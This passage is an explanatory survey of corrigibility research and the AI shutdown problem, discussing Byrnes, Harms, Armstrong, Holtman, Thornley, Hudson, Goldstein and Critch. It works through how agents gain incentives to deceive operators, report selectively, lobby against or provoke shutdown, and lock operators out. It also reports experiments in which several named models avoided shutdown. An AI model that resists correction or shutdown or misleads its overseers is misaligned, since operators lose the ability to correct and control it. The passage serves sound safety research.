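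### A task and a preference for human control

People could survive on a millionth of the resources while an AI ran everything else. If designers want operators to stay in charge, S has to cover what happens to all the resources, so that the agent can't satisfy it by setting aside a small share. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the operators will stop the agent's task, and that stopping it would reduce D by its full range. Leaving them in charge then lowers D by a tenth of its range on average, so S needs a weight of more than 1/11.

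A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), the researcher Steven Byrnes proposes combining corrigibility with an ordinary task, such as making paperclips. The AI scores each plan on how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two scores, perhaps by a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both.

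The paperclip score depends only on the final state of the world, while the control score depends on everything that happens on the way there. If the control score counted only whether humans end up in control, the AI could overpower them now, hand control back much later, and still score well. Counting whether humans remain in control throughout rules that out. Byrnes thinks earlier attempts at corrigibility struggled because researchers tried to derive it from preferences about future states alone.

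He argues that nothing about rational choice requires an agent to have preferences only about outcomes. The diner who keeps paying to swap one pizza for another is wasting money if they care only about which pizza they end up with, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth. Humans care about both results and how they get them, and they have still been able to invent rockets.

Byrnes expects that such an AI wouldn't deliberately remove its own preference for human control, because a plan to remove it, or to build a successor without it, would score very badly on control. This argument doesn't cover accidental changes. He also concedes that the AI would make fewer paperclips than one that cared only about paperclips, but he regards this as part of the strategic situation people are in rather than a flaw in the design.

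Byrnes is less sure how the AI would learn the idea of human control, or what it would do in strange situations where that idea broke down. The AI might give lower ratings to plans that led into such situations, or ask a person what they meant. He calls this an important and hard open question, but doesn't know of an argument that it dooms the approach.

The choice of a weighted average matters here too. Suppose the AI is considering three plans:

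| Plan | Control | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Let the operators review each decision | 1 | 0.6 |
| Seize control from the operators | 0 | 1 |
| Tell the operators only what will make them agree | 0.9 | 1 |

Open review is better than seizing control if control has a weight of more than 2/7, or about 29%, but it beats selective reporting only if that weight is more than 80%. Selective reporting still fits the AI's idea of control quite well because the operators make the decisions, even though the AI has chosen what they will decide. A mixture that rejects an obvious takeover can therefore accept a gradual loss of control. Byrnes leaves room for a more complicated rule than an average, and a designer could, for example, give control strict priority over the task.

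One commenter replied that the proposal was too abstract to assess, and that if it works, Byrnes should be able to describe a toy environment and write the preference for human control as a mathematical function. Another pointed out that earlier formal work on corrigibility had used utility functions over whole histories, so the restriction to future states could not explain why that work had failed. Byrnes accepted the correction about the earlier papers, but still thought that leading sceptics were picturing AIs that cared only about long-term results.

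The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also places some hope in AIs that refuse to seize power despite otherwise strange motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but says that relying on it with smarter-than-human AIs is extremely dangerous.

### Correction as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that designers should leave the task out of the AI's goals. He calls his strategy "Corrigibility as Singular Target", or CAST. The AI's overriding objective is to empower a designated person or group to guide, correct and control it. It would still do useful work, but only because those people had asked for it. If they told it to bring coffee, it would check that nobody would get burned or upset, and then bring it. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility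 as a Singular Target*, propose this strategy for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems.

In an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms argues that mixing corrigibility with a separate task makes an AI fragile, because the task creates drives that work directly against correction. For example, an AI that wants to cure cancer can cure more of it if it keeps running, gathers resources and prevents anyone from changing its goal.

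The danger is greatest when an AI has learned its task slightly wrong. Suppose developers train an AI to be both ethical and corrigible, and it learns a crude version of ethics. Correcting the mistake would make the AI less ethical by its own crude standard, so it has a motive to hide the mistake. Harms hopes that an AI trained only to be corrigible, even if it learned this imperfectly, would let its developers fix the remaining flaws and perhaps help them.

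Harms doesn't claim that every mixture must fail, since the result would depend on the other goals, their weights and the available actions. Harms also thinks mixed goals can be stable. An AI that cares 60% about paperclips and 40% about staples might make only paperclips, but it would keep its interest in staples in case they became easier to make. Byrnes relies on the same kind of stability when he expects an AI to keep its preference for human control. This stability worries Harms, because a mistaken task goal will last just as well.

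Byrnes and Harms make different predictions about an AI whose operators discover a flaw in its task goal and ask to change it. Byrnes expects the AI to accept, because any plan to resist would score badly on control. Harms expects the task goal to give the AI a reason to resist, since the revised AI would do less of what the present one wants. If the AI maximises a weighted sum of the two objectives, the outcome depends on the sizes of these two effects. Open resistance may lower the control score too much to be worthwhile. A misleading report that persuades the operators to leave the goal alone may lower it very little, and the AI has more to gain from such a report the further the correction would move its goal.

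Harms wants the weight on the dangerous objective D to be exactly zero. The tolerable weight on D then no longer matters, and the safe objective S can have a very small safety margin, provided the best policy for S is safe. But developers can't set the weights inside a trained model by hand. If training leaves some trace of a task goal, D has a positive weight and safety depends on the margin again, unless the AI helps its developers find and remove the trace.

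Harms has since become less confident about that last step. A small change to an AI's internal workings may greatly change how corrigible it is, and a small improvement in corrigibility may require a completely different design. Developers might also remove the visible signs of a problem without fixing it. Harms also found a serious error in the proposed mathematical definition of empowering people. The definition measured people's power against a baseline, and an AI could raise its score by making the baseline worse. To do so, it could ruin the world when people's instructions reflected their values, which is exactly the situation it would really be in. Harms now recommends discarding the formula but not the strategy.

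The strategy has other drawbacks. A purely corrigible AI has no moral objections, so if the people in charge asked for a biological weapon, it would check that they understood the consequences and then build one. Harms calls the plan extremely dangerous and would prefer to slow AI development. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen doubts that attempting it would make a superintelligent AI behave any better on an early try. When Wiblin recorded the interview, no benchmarks, training runs or papers had tested CAST in practice, so only argument supported the claim that a single goal is easier to correct than a mixture.

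## What if the agent can affect whether its operators are present?

Harms worried that a task goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction. A mixture can give it such a reason even when neither component would on its own. In most of the comparisons so far, p was fixed. But a robot that can lock a door, send a false message or set off a fire alarm can change p, so the weights in its objective depend on its actions.

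Suppose the laboratory robot can score 0.6 on U_P if its operators are present and 1.0 on U_A if they are absent. Its expected utility is

0.6 × p + 1.0 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.4p.

At p = 0.9 this is 0.64, and at p = 0.1 it is 0.96. The robot would therefore sacrifice up to 0.32 in utility, half of what it could otherwise expect, to lower p from 0.9 to 0.1.

Neither component rewards removing the operators, because U_P only ranks worlds where they are present and U_A only ranks worlds where they are absent. The incentive comes from comparing 0.6 on U_P's scale with 1.0 on U_A's, and neither function was designed for that comparison. While p was fixed, adding a constant to U_A had no effect on the robot's choices. Now the constant determines whether the robot prefers the operators present or absent. If a designer subtracts 0.8 from every U_A score, absence is worth only 0.2, and the robot would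 rather lock the operators in than let them go home.

A safe fallback no longer protects the mixture either. Let f be a safe policy that scores 0.6 with operators and 1.0 without them, and leaves p at 0.9. Let u be an unsafe policy that scores 0.5 and 0.9, and lowers p to 0.1. f scores higher than u on both objectives, but its expected utility is only 0.64, compared with 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86 for u. The earlier proof gave both policies the same weights, but here the weights differ. f is guaranteed a higher expected utility, whatever the policies do to p, only if its lower score exceeds u's higher one, so it would need to score more than 0.9 even with the operators present.

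A designer might add a penalty for driving the operators away. If the penalty is part of U_P, it counts only when the attempt fails and the operators remain. With a 10% chance of failure, the penalty would have to be at least 3.2, on a scale where the robot's best score is 1. A penalty of about 0.36 in U_A would be enough, but the designer would then have to define "driving away". Soares and colleagues object that such a penalty gives an agent a reason to look for methods the definition doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs this search, even if the designers expect the search to fail.

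### The shutdown problem

The best-studied case of this incentive is the shutdown problem: designing a useful agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the command. A press of the shutdown button takes the place of the operators' absence. Soares and colleagues want a utility function that gives the agent reason to:

- shut down if somebody presses the button
- do nothing to prevent a press
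- do nothing to cause a press
- build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey the button too
- otherwise maximise the normal utility function, U_N.

In their three-step model, the agent acts once before the programmers decide whether to press the button and once after. Only the first action can affect whether they press it, and the agent chooses that action by predicting what will follow.

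Suppose normal operation is worth 10 under U_N, and shutting down after a press is worth c. If the agent leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance of a press, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c. Deceiving its programmers would reduce the value of normal operation to 9 and the chance of a press to 10%. The expected utility would then be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is better than leaving the button alone if c is below 7.75. Provoking the programmers would also reduce the value of normal operation to 9, but would raise the chance of a press to 90%. The expected utility would then be 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is better than leaving the button alone if c is above 10.25.

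The agent therefore leaves the button alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation reduces utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues prove in general that such an agent will give up utility to prevent a press if c is low enough, and to cause one if c is high enough. If an agent with a high c can't reach its own button, it might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it.

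In this simple model, a designer can remove both incentives by setting c to the highest value of U_N that the agent can achieve. But the right value of c changes as the agent's prospects change. If an agent starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, it can expect more from carrying on, so it now has a reason to prevent its shutdown.

### A compensating constant

Armstrong's remedy is to have the agent calculate the balancing amount itself. In the laboratory example, the robot adds 0.4 to U_P when operators are present. Its expected utility is then 1.0 whether or not they are present, and so 1.0 at every value of p. The robot therefore has no reason to use any resources to change p.

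In general, the amount added under a policy π is V_A(π) − V_P(π). The robot's expected utility becomes

p × [V_P(π) + V_A(π) − V_P(π)] + (1 − p) × V_A(π) = V_A(π).

Neither p nor V_P appears in the result. Until the robot learns whether its operators are present, it acts as if they were certainly absent, so its behaviour depends only on U_A. If U_A is the dangerous component, the remedy gives it all the weight until then. Subtracting the same amount from U_A leaves V_P(π) instead, and the robot acts as if the operators were certainly present. Armstrong notes that the two versions lead to very different behaviour. A designer who trusts U_P more than U_A has good reason to choose the second version.

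Once the robot learns which case holds, it follows the utility function for that case. The added amount depends only on what has already happened, so it changes the value of every remaining option equally. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes three uses for such techniques. They can make rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence it, make an agent behave as if an event could never happen, or move an agent from one reward function to another as if it had not expected the change.

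It isn't enough for the operators' presence and absence to have equal value on average. Suppose supplies arrive on half of all nights, and the robot is most useful to its operators on those nights.

| | Operators present | Operators absent | Present, with 0.4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| No delivery | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The averages are still 0.6 and 1.0, so adding 0.4 makes them equal. But the robot can now get an average of 1.1 instead of 1.0 by keeping the operators in the building after a delivery and sending them away if none comes. To remove this incentive, the designer has to add 0.2 after a delivery and 0.6 otherwise.

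The balance therefore has to hold given every earlier event that bears on whether the operators are present. Armstrong's 2010 note *Utility indifference* achieves this by grouping all possible worlds that share the same history up to the event. Within each group, it gives the worlds where the event happens the same expected utility as the worlds where it doesn't. Because the worlds in a group are identical until the event, nothing the agent learns beforehand can rule out some of them and leave others, so the balance still holds. A single average amount is enough only if the event has the same probability in every group.

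A later version of "Cake or Death", Armstrong's example of an agent unsure whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths, shows that an agent can have an incentive to avoid guidance even if the answer wouldn't change the probability of either goal on average. The agent can make three of one product or one of the other, and will learn which is easy before it acts. It still gives each goal a probability of one half, so making three of the easy product has an expected value of 1.5. If it asked for guidance, it would be told that the right goal is the hard one. It would then make one of the hard product, worth 1, so it prefers not to ask. The answer would move the probability that cake is right from one half to zero if cake is easy, and to one if death is easy, which averages to one half. The incentive to avoid the answer disappears only if asking can't shift the expected probability of either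 goal, even given a fact such as "cake is easy".

For a real shutdown button, Armstrong suggests sending the signal through a random device that almost always lets it pass. The agent is indifferent to what the device does, so it behaves as if the device will block the signal. The designer then only has to define the device, which is much simpler than defining every way the agent could be shut down. (A proposal by Jessica Taylor also relies on a rare event of this kind.) The 2010 note recommends using a quantum measurement for the device, partly because its probability stays constant. If the agent could work out in advance that one result was impossible, calculating the balancing amount would involve dividing zero by zero.

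### What an indifferent agent neglects

When Soares and colleagues applied this remedy to their three-step model, the agent shut down when the button was pressed and wouldn't give up anything to change the chance of a press. But before the press, it behaved exactly like an agent that maximised U_N and believed nobody would press the button, and this had two bad effects.

One problem is an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose the agent will see a coin toss that is worth 10 under U_N for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected value of U_N without a press would be 10, and the compensation would make a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.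 An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would shut it down.

Here too, the balance holds only on average. If the agent calculated the compensation separately for heads and tails, a press after tails would be worth 0 and the arm would gain it nothing. But that calculation needs the value of the button staying unpressed after tails, which the arm makes impossible. A random device that nobody can influence avoids the problem. Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent might instead base the calculation on what would happen if nobody pressed the button, rather than on what an unpressed button indicates about the coin.

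The other effect is harder to fix. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the shutdown button would reduce U_N by a thousandth of a unit. If the agent doesn't do it, the machines will keep running after someone presses the button, which has very low utility under the shutdown function U_S. The agent still won't do it, because the compensation makes up for anything it loses under U_S. Soares and colleagues prove that it won't give up any U_N, however little, to make its successors obey the button. Armstrong adds that an indifferent agent won't protect the button either, and may take it apart if it needs the materials.

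An agent that is indifferent to its own interruption can also benefit from another agent's. The forum post *Indifference* describes two self-driving cars that will race on a tropical track but are training on a cold one, where ice sometimes forms. When a car skids, a human controller brakes it remotely. Compensation prevents the car from learning to avoid ice, which would be counterproductive in the race. Each car then learns to force the other onto the ice, because the braking will slow its rival. The post's solution is to compensate every agent for changes to any agent's reward. A commenter points out that this requires knowing a lot about all the agents in advance, and that a new agent could upset the balance.

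### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tries to fix the neglect of successors. The agent's reward function is part of the simulated world, so the agent can change or lose it. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives a one-off correction equal to the reward it could have expected from that moment under its normal reward function, minus the reward it can expect under the new one. Holtman's model includes the full history in the state of the world, so the correction takes account of everything that has happened up to the button press.

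Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory and perfectly foresees the results of its actions. In each of 25 steps it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. Petrol cars earn 2 each until people press a button to stop their production, and −2 each afterwards. Electric cars always earn 1 each. People will press the button after six steps, but the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

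Without the correction, the agent lobbied to delay the button press even when one lobbying action moved it by only a tenth of a step. With enough lobbying power, it prevented the press for the whole run. Holtman also tried changing the reward for electric cars after the press. The agent lobbied for delay at 1.5 and for an earlier press at 2.5, and refrained from lobbying only at 2.0. With the correction, it built petrol cars for six steps, switched to electric cars and never lobbied, even when one action could have moved the press by five steps.

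Holtman then gave the agent new options. In one simulation, a process would destroy its ability to build electric cars at step 10. The agent could have prevented this by giving up one car, but it didn't, and after the breakdown it built nothing. It was also indifferent to whether a second petrol assembly line could be stopped. Holtman fixed both problems by adding a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which the agent could not do reasonably well after a press. But the penalty wouldn't cover a subsidiary plant that made only petrol engines, because the reward after the press counted only complete cars.

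Whether the agent interfered with the button also depended on how this affected output. It pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised output in that step by 1%, but did neither when doing so lowered output by 1%. Holtman concludes that designers should make tampering use up substantial physical resources. In another simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars to delete its correction, and the agent refused four cars but accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, the visitor had to offer about 5,000 cars. But such a large penalty also lets a blackmailer extract cars by making implausible threats to change the function.

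Holtman proves that the corrected agent behaves as intended if three conditions hold. The agent must be able to preserve its reward function, the rewards must not depend on which reward function it has, and nothing else in the world may depend on which one it has. Without the last condition, the agent may build a device that would sabotage electric car production if the agent had the pure post-press reward function. The device lowers the amount that the correction subtracts. The agent's actual reward function contains the correction and so doesn't set off the device, so the agent now gains from a press. Holtman gives a more complex correction that avoids this problem, but acknowledges a later finding that an agent which meets all the formal criteria may still lobby for other reasons.

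### Thornley's three theorems

All these agents maximise a total. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that the difficulty extends to agents that satisfy much weaker conditions.

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it will try to prevent one. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent:

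- ranks two prospects the same way whatever other options it has
- thinks at least one step ahead
- doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button
- doesn't mind shifting probability between prospects it regards as equally good
- has transitive preferences
- prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.

The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. It keeps the assumptions about other options and transitivity, and adds completeness, meaning the agent either prefers one of two prospects or regards them as exactly equal. So if the agent has no preference between X and Y, and it prefers Z to X, it must also prefer Z to Y. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It might find zero to five facts before an early shutdown, or zero to five before a late one. Pairing each short life with each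 long life gives 36 pairs, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the button pressed or left unpressed.

The Third Theorem covers agents for which manipulation requires a sacrifice. It assumes completeness, transitivity and the same independence from other options. It also assumes that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when it shuts down. If such an agent is patient enough to accept less now for more later, it will also accept less now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. For example, suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down before or after a day without discoveries. Then it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101. More patient agents will give up more,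 but patience also helps make an agent useful.

The Second Theorem helps to explain why exact indifference is fragile. Thornley's later paper, *The Shutdown Problem*, gives the example of two envelopes that each contain three dollars. You are indifferent between them, but if somebody adds a dollar to one, you will prefer it. Similarly, the laboratory robot is indifferent to its operators' presence while both cases are worth 1.0. If it finds a way to score 1.01 in their absence and the compensation stays at 0.4, it will give up as much as 0.008 of utility to bring p from 0.9 to 0.1. Armstrong's remedy works only because the compensation changes whenever the robot's prospects do, which Thornley classes as a violation of the assumption about other options. Thornley's own solution relies on a different kind of preference. A person may have no preference between a career as an accountant and one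 as a clown, even after one salary rises by a dollar, and the solution uses this kind of missing preference.

Designers might instead try to train an agent to dislike manipulating its button, which would violate the third assumption of the First Theorem. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that appeared in training, or its dislike might be too weak to stop it when manipulation offered an unusually large gain.

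Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how much the theorems and related arguments show about catastrophic risk. An agent may value human welfare as well as its task, so we can't predict that it will resist shutdown without knowing its goals and their weights. The laboratory robot, for example, has no reason to remove its operators if both cases are worth 0.6. Thorstad also distinguishes preferences in general from preferences given a request, using the example of a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when told to. But a dog that always obeys might still prefer to stay out of earshot, and the First Theorem is about what an agent does before the request arrives.

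As Thorstad reports, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to comply, o3 still avoided shutdown in 2% of runs, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was necessary. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophes, because the tasks involved no serious harm and clearer instructions removed most of the resistance.

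### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) replaces the exact balance with a small bonus. In its example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. One square on its route may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere blocks them. If designers penalise refusing a request, the agent detours to the button. If they reward accepting one, it goes back and forth over the square to trigger a request.

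Hudson lets the agent refuse any request without penalty, so it has no reason to take a detour. The agent chooses each action according to the reward it would expect if it refused all requests, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Going straight to the target and accepting requests now scores highest. The agent considers only the reward for its current action, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal without reducing performance, and confirms the behaviour in grid worlds. In a separate test, a prompt based on the method greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown.

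In the laboratory, the robot would judge each plan as if it could ignore its operators' corrections, then accept those corrections for the bonus. It would gain nothing by driving the operators away as long as doing so had some downside for it. If a way of blocking corrections had no downside, the robot would have no reason to avoid it, so Hudson advises designers to give disruption at least a slight downside. The method also requires the agent to predict accurately what would happen if it refused corrections, even though it is trained to accept them.

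### Weighing utility functions the agent may later have

In *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein changes how the agent adds up its utilities. He adapts a theory that Richard Pettigrew developed for people whose choices will change what they want. The agent judges each action by a weighted average of its present utility function and the one it would have after taking that action.

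Suppose an AI has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 to it. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more. If it lets people change its goal, it will make 500 staples instead, each worth 10 under the new function. An ordinary maximiser refuses, because under its present function refusing is worth 1,000 and accepting is worth 500. Goldstein's agent gives the present and new functions equal weight, so accepting is worth (500 + 5,000)/2 = 2,750, and it accepts.

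The extra reward is necessary. If each staple were worth only 1, accepting would score 500 and the agent would refuse. It accepts only if each staple is worth more than 3. But an agent that responds to extra reward will also seek it out. It might raise its own reward to 10 per paperclip, or manipulate people into doing so. Like the laboratory robot, it tries to bring about whichever case has the higher score.

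One of Goldstein's two solutions is to give less weight to more generous utility functions. The agent is indifferent to the change if the staple function has a weight of 1/9 when staples are worth 10 each, or 1/99 when they are worth 100 each. This is another compensating adjustment, and it too has to change whenever the agent's prospects do.

The other solution is to penalise effort. The agent considers its future utility functions only when an action is easy, and judges difficult actions by its present function alone. Accepting an offered change is easy, while manipulating people into making the offer is hard, so people can control which changes attract the agent. Goldstein acknowledges that the agent might still use easy nudges that slightly raise the chance of a generous new function, and suggests combining the two penalties. A series of easy actions can also add up to a difficult one.

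One commenter asked how the agent would measure effort. Goldstein suggested counting computing power or basic actions, but called both ideas sketchy. The same commenter disputed Goldstein's claim that indifference methods have to deal with each new goal separately, arguing that later versions allow repeated changes. Another raised the problem of "fully updated deference", in which an agent that has learned all it can from people no longer has a reason to defer to them. A third asked whether the agent was just an ordinary maximiser with a more complicated utility function. Goldstein agreed that it could be described that way, and said what matters is whether the resulting AI is safer.

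## What happens to the weights as the agent learns more?

The weights in the operator-presence model are the agent's probabilities, so they change whenever it gets new evidence about whether its operators are present. The agent can get this evidence even if it does nothing to influence their presence. A mixture that is safe while the agent is unsure can therefore become dangerous once it has learned more, even if neither objective has changed.

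### From one in a thousand to even odds

Suppose the laboratory robot starts out 99.9% sure that its operators are present. U_P is a safe objective with a margin m of 0.1, and U_A is a dangerous one with a range R of 1. The earlier threshold guarantees that the mixture is safe while the odds of absence are below m/R, or 1 to 10. The odds start at 1 to 999, about a hundredth of that limit.

One night the lights are off, nobody has used a door badge for twelve hours, and nobody answers the robot's messages. Suppose these signs are 1,000 times more likely if the operators are absent than if they are present. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds of absence by 1,000, from 1:999 to 1,000:999. The robot now puts the probability that the operators are absent at about 50%.

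| How much likelier the evidence is under absence | Probability of absence afterwards | Certainly safe? |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 0.1% | Yes |
| 10 times | 1.0% | Yes |
| 100 times | 9.1% | No, by a hair |
| 1,000 times | 50% | No |
| 10,000 times | 91% | No |

At even odds, the threshold guarantees safety only if the margin of U_P is larger than the range of U_A. That is impossible when both functions run from 0 to 1.

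The evidence can build up gradually. Ten independent clues, each only twice as likely if absence is true than if it is false, multiply the odds of absence by 1,024. An engineer who tested the robot with any one of these clues alone would see no change in its behaviour.

Misleading evidence has the same effect, because the robot can respond only to what it observes. Suppose the operators are absent on 1,000 nights out of a million. Signs of their absence appear on all of those nights, and also on one in 1,000 of the others, or 999 nights, perhaps because of a fire drill or a network failure. When the robot sees the signs, it is right to put the probability of absence at about one half, but if that probability is enough for it to take over the site, it will do so on 999 nights when its operators are there.

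Someone who wanted a takeover could also fake the signs that the operators are absent. If the robot thought that faults and fakes produced these signs on 1.1% of nights when operators were present, seeing them would raise its probability of absence to only about 8%, and the mixture would stay safe. But the robot would also be slower to recognise a real absence.

### Waiting and keeping options open

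An agent that expects to learn more has a reason to wait. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that makes this precise. Let E stand for each thing the agent might learn, and f for each action it could take. Then

sum over E of P(E) × (best expected utility of any f, given E) ≥ best expected utility of any f now.

An agent that ignored the new information would do as well as it does now, so being able to use the information can't make the agent worse off on average.

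Suppose the approved procedure scores 1 on U_P and 0 on U_A, while a takeover scores 0 on U_P and 1 on U_A. If the robot assigns a 0.1% probability to absence, the procedure has an expected utility of 0.999 and the takeover 0.001. If the robot will know by midnight whether anyone is there, waiting has an expected utility of 1, provided that it can still choose either action then.

Now somebody asks the robot to hand in a master key that it would need for the takeover. Keeping the key is worth 0.001 to the robot, even though it is almost certain that using the key would be wrong. It will keep the key unless handing it in is worth more. An agent can therefore act safely now while preserving its ability to do something dangerous later.

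Good's theorem assumes that learning is free, and that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real AI systems will meet these conditions, partly because exact updating is computationally intractable in large problems. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because the information might be misleading. Such an agent has less reason to keep the key, but also less reason to ask its operators what they want.

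### Three ways to set the weights

Instead of letting the weights follow the agent's beliefs, a designer could fix them in advance, or choose one complete policy before any evidence arrives. In the original laboratory example, the robot was 70% sure that staff were present. Holding the synthesis scored 10 on U_P and 0 on U_A, and running the full batch scored 0 on U_P and 10 on U_A. With a reliable camera on the staff entrance, the designs compare as follows.

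| Design | When the camera shows nobody | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights follow beliefs | Runs the full batch | 10 |
| Weights fixed at 0.7 and 0.3 | Holds the synthesis | 7 |
| One policy chosen in advance | Runs the full batch | 10 |

Letting the weights follow the robot's beliefs makes the best use of evidence, but the robot's safety then depends on what it happens to see. If U_A is dangerous, seeing a dark building is enough to make the robot dangerous.

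With fixed weights, evidence that the building is empty, whether real or fake, cannot give U_A more influence. This loses 3 points here, because the robot holds the synthesis all night in an empty building. The robot could also get around the fixed weights by setting the timer from the earlier example before the night begins. The timer starts the full batch at midnight unless someone cancels. It is worth 10 even at fixed weights, so the robot sets it, and the batch runs in the empty building. To keep the weights fixed in practice, the designer has to stop the robot from passing its decisions to devices that respond to evidence.

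A policy chosen in advance can include a rule such as "hold if the camera shows people, run the batch if it doesn't". Critch and Russell use Bellman's principle of optimality, a standard result that the best overall policy is also the best choice at each step given the evidence so far. An agent that remembers everything and updates correctly therefore behaves the same whether it follows such a policy or its weights change with its beliefs. With a policy chosen in advance, operators can read it before the robot starts and remove a dangerous branch. But 30 yes-or-no clues give more than a billion combinations, and the policy may respond badly to a situation that nobody considered when choosing it.

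### Betting on the colour of a cake

The 3 points lost by fixing the weights are an instance of a general result. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers an agent that serves two parties with different beliefs and goals. It proves that under a Pareto-optimal policy, weight shifts over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the agent observes.

Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They agree to a bet in which Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

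No fixed weights can give both Alice and Bob 27. At weights where the robot splits the cake, each gets 20, and at more unequal weights one of them gets nothing. When Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could choose based on the colour, but Alice would still never get more than half. The same is true for Bob when his weight is 1/3.

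In Critch's theorem, the agent instead chooses each action to maximise

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁ is the probability that party 1 gave to the agent's observations so far, given the agent's actions, and E₁[U₁] is party 1's expected utility according to its own beliefs. P₂ and E₂[U₂] are the same quantities for party 2. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become proportional to 0.9 and 0.1. Alice then has 90% of the total weight, which is above 2/3, so the robot gives her the cake.

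If they were each only 60% sure of their colour, the winner's weight would be 60% and the robot would split the cake. Alice and Bob would want this too, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them.

The proof uses the hidden coin toss described earlier. As the agent observes more, it uses Bayes' rule to update its probability for each side of the coin, and the weights change accordingly. If the parties have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

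In the operator-presence model, a designer who freezes the weight on U_A therefore gives up Pareto optimality for safety. That may be a good trade because, under the theorem, weight shifts towards the party that predicts better, however harmful its goals are. Critch calls the result a little counterintuitive, since a party gains influence over what the agent should do by being right about the world.

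He also lists several limits. For example, the parties must know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they may have reasons to misreport what they believe.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built an agent of this kind and ran it in FrozenLake, a small grid world where an agent crosses ice to reach a goal. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed it had a 20% chance of slipping to an unintended neighbouring square on each move.

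When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move was 1.25 times as likely under the first party's beliefs, so eight in a row raised that party's weight relative to the other's about sixfold. The agent turned towards goal 1 at the ninth frame. When the same policy ran on slippery ice, its first move slipped. The first party had considered slipping impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2.

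Desai and colleagues also asked how the losing party would judge its prospects during a run, since a party that expects to lose might stop cooperating. From each position, they ran 100 simulations based on that party's beliefs. When goal 2 lost, its party's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned at frame 9, then dropped sharply. When goal 1 lost, its party could tell after the slip that the agent would never reach that goal. These runs confirm that the agent settles bets as the theorem predicts, but they did not test whether real people would keep to a deal after losing a bet.

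A robot certain that nobody could be in the building while the alarm was set would treat the alarm as the first party's mistake. One such observation would reduce the weight on U_P to zero, and no later evidence could restore it.

### Deference that depends on doubt

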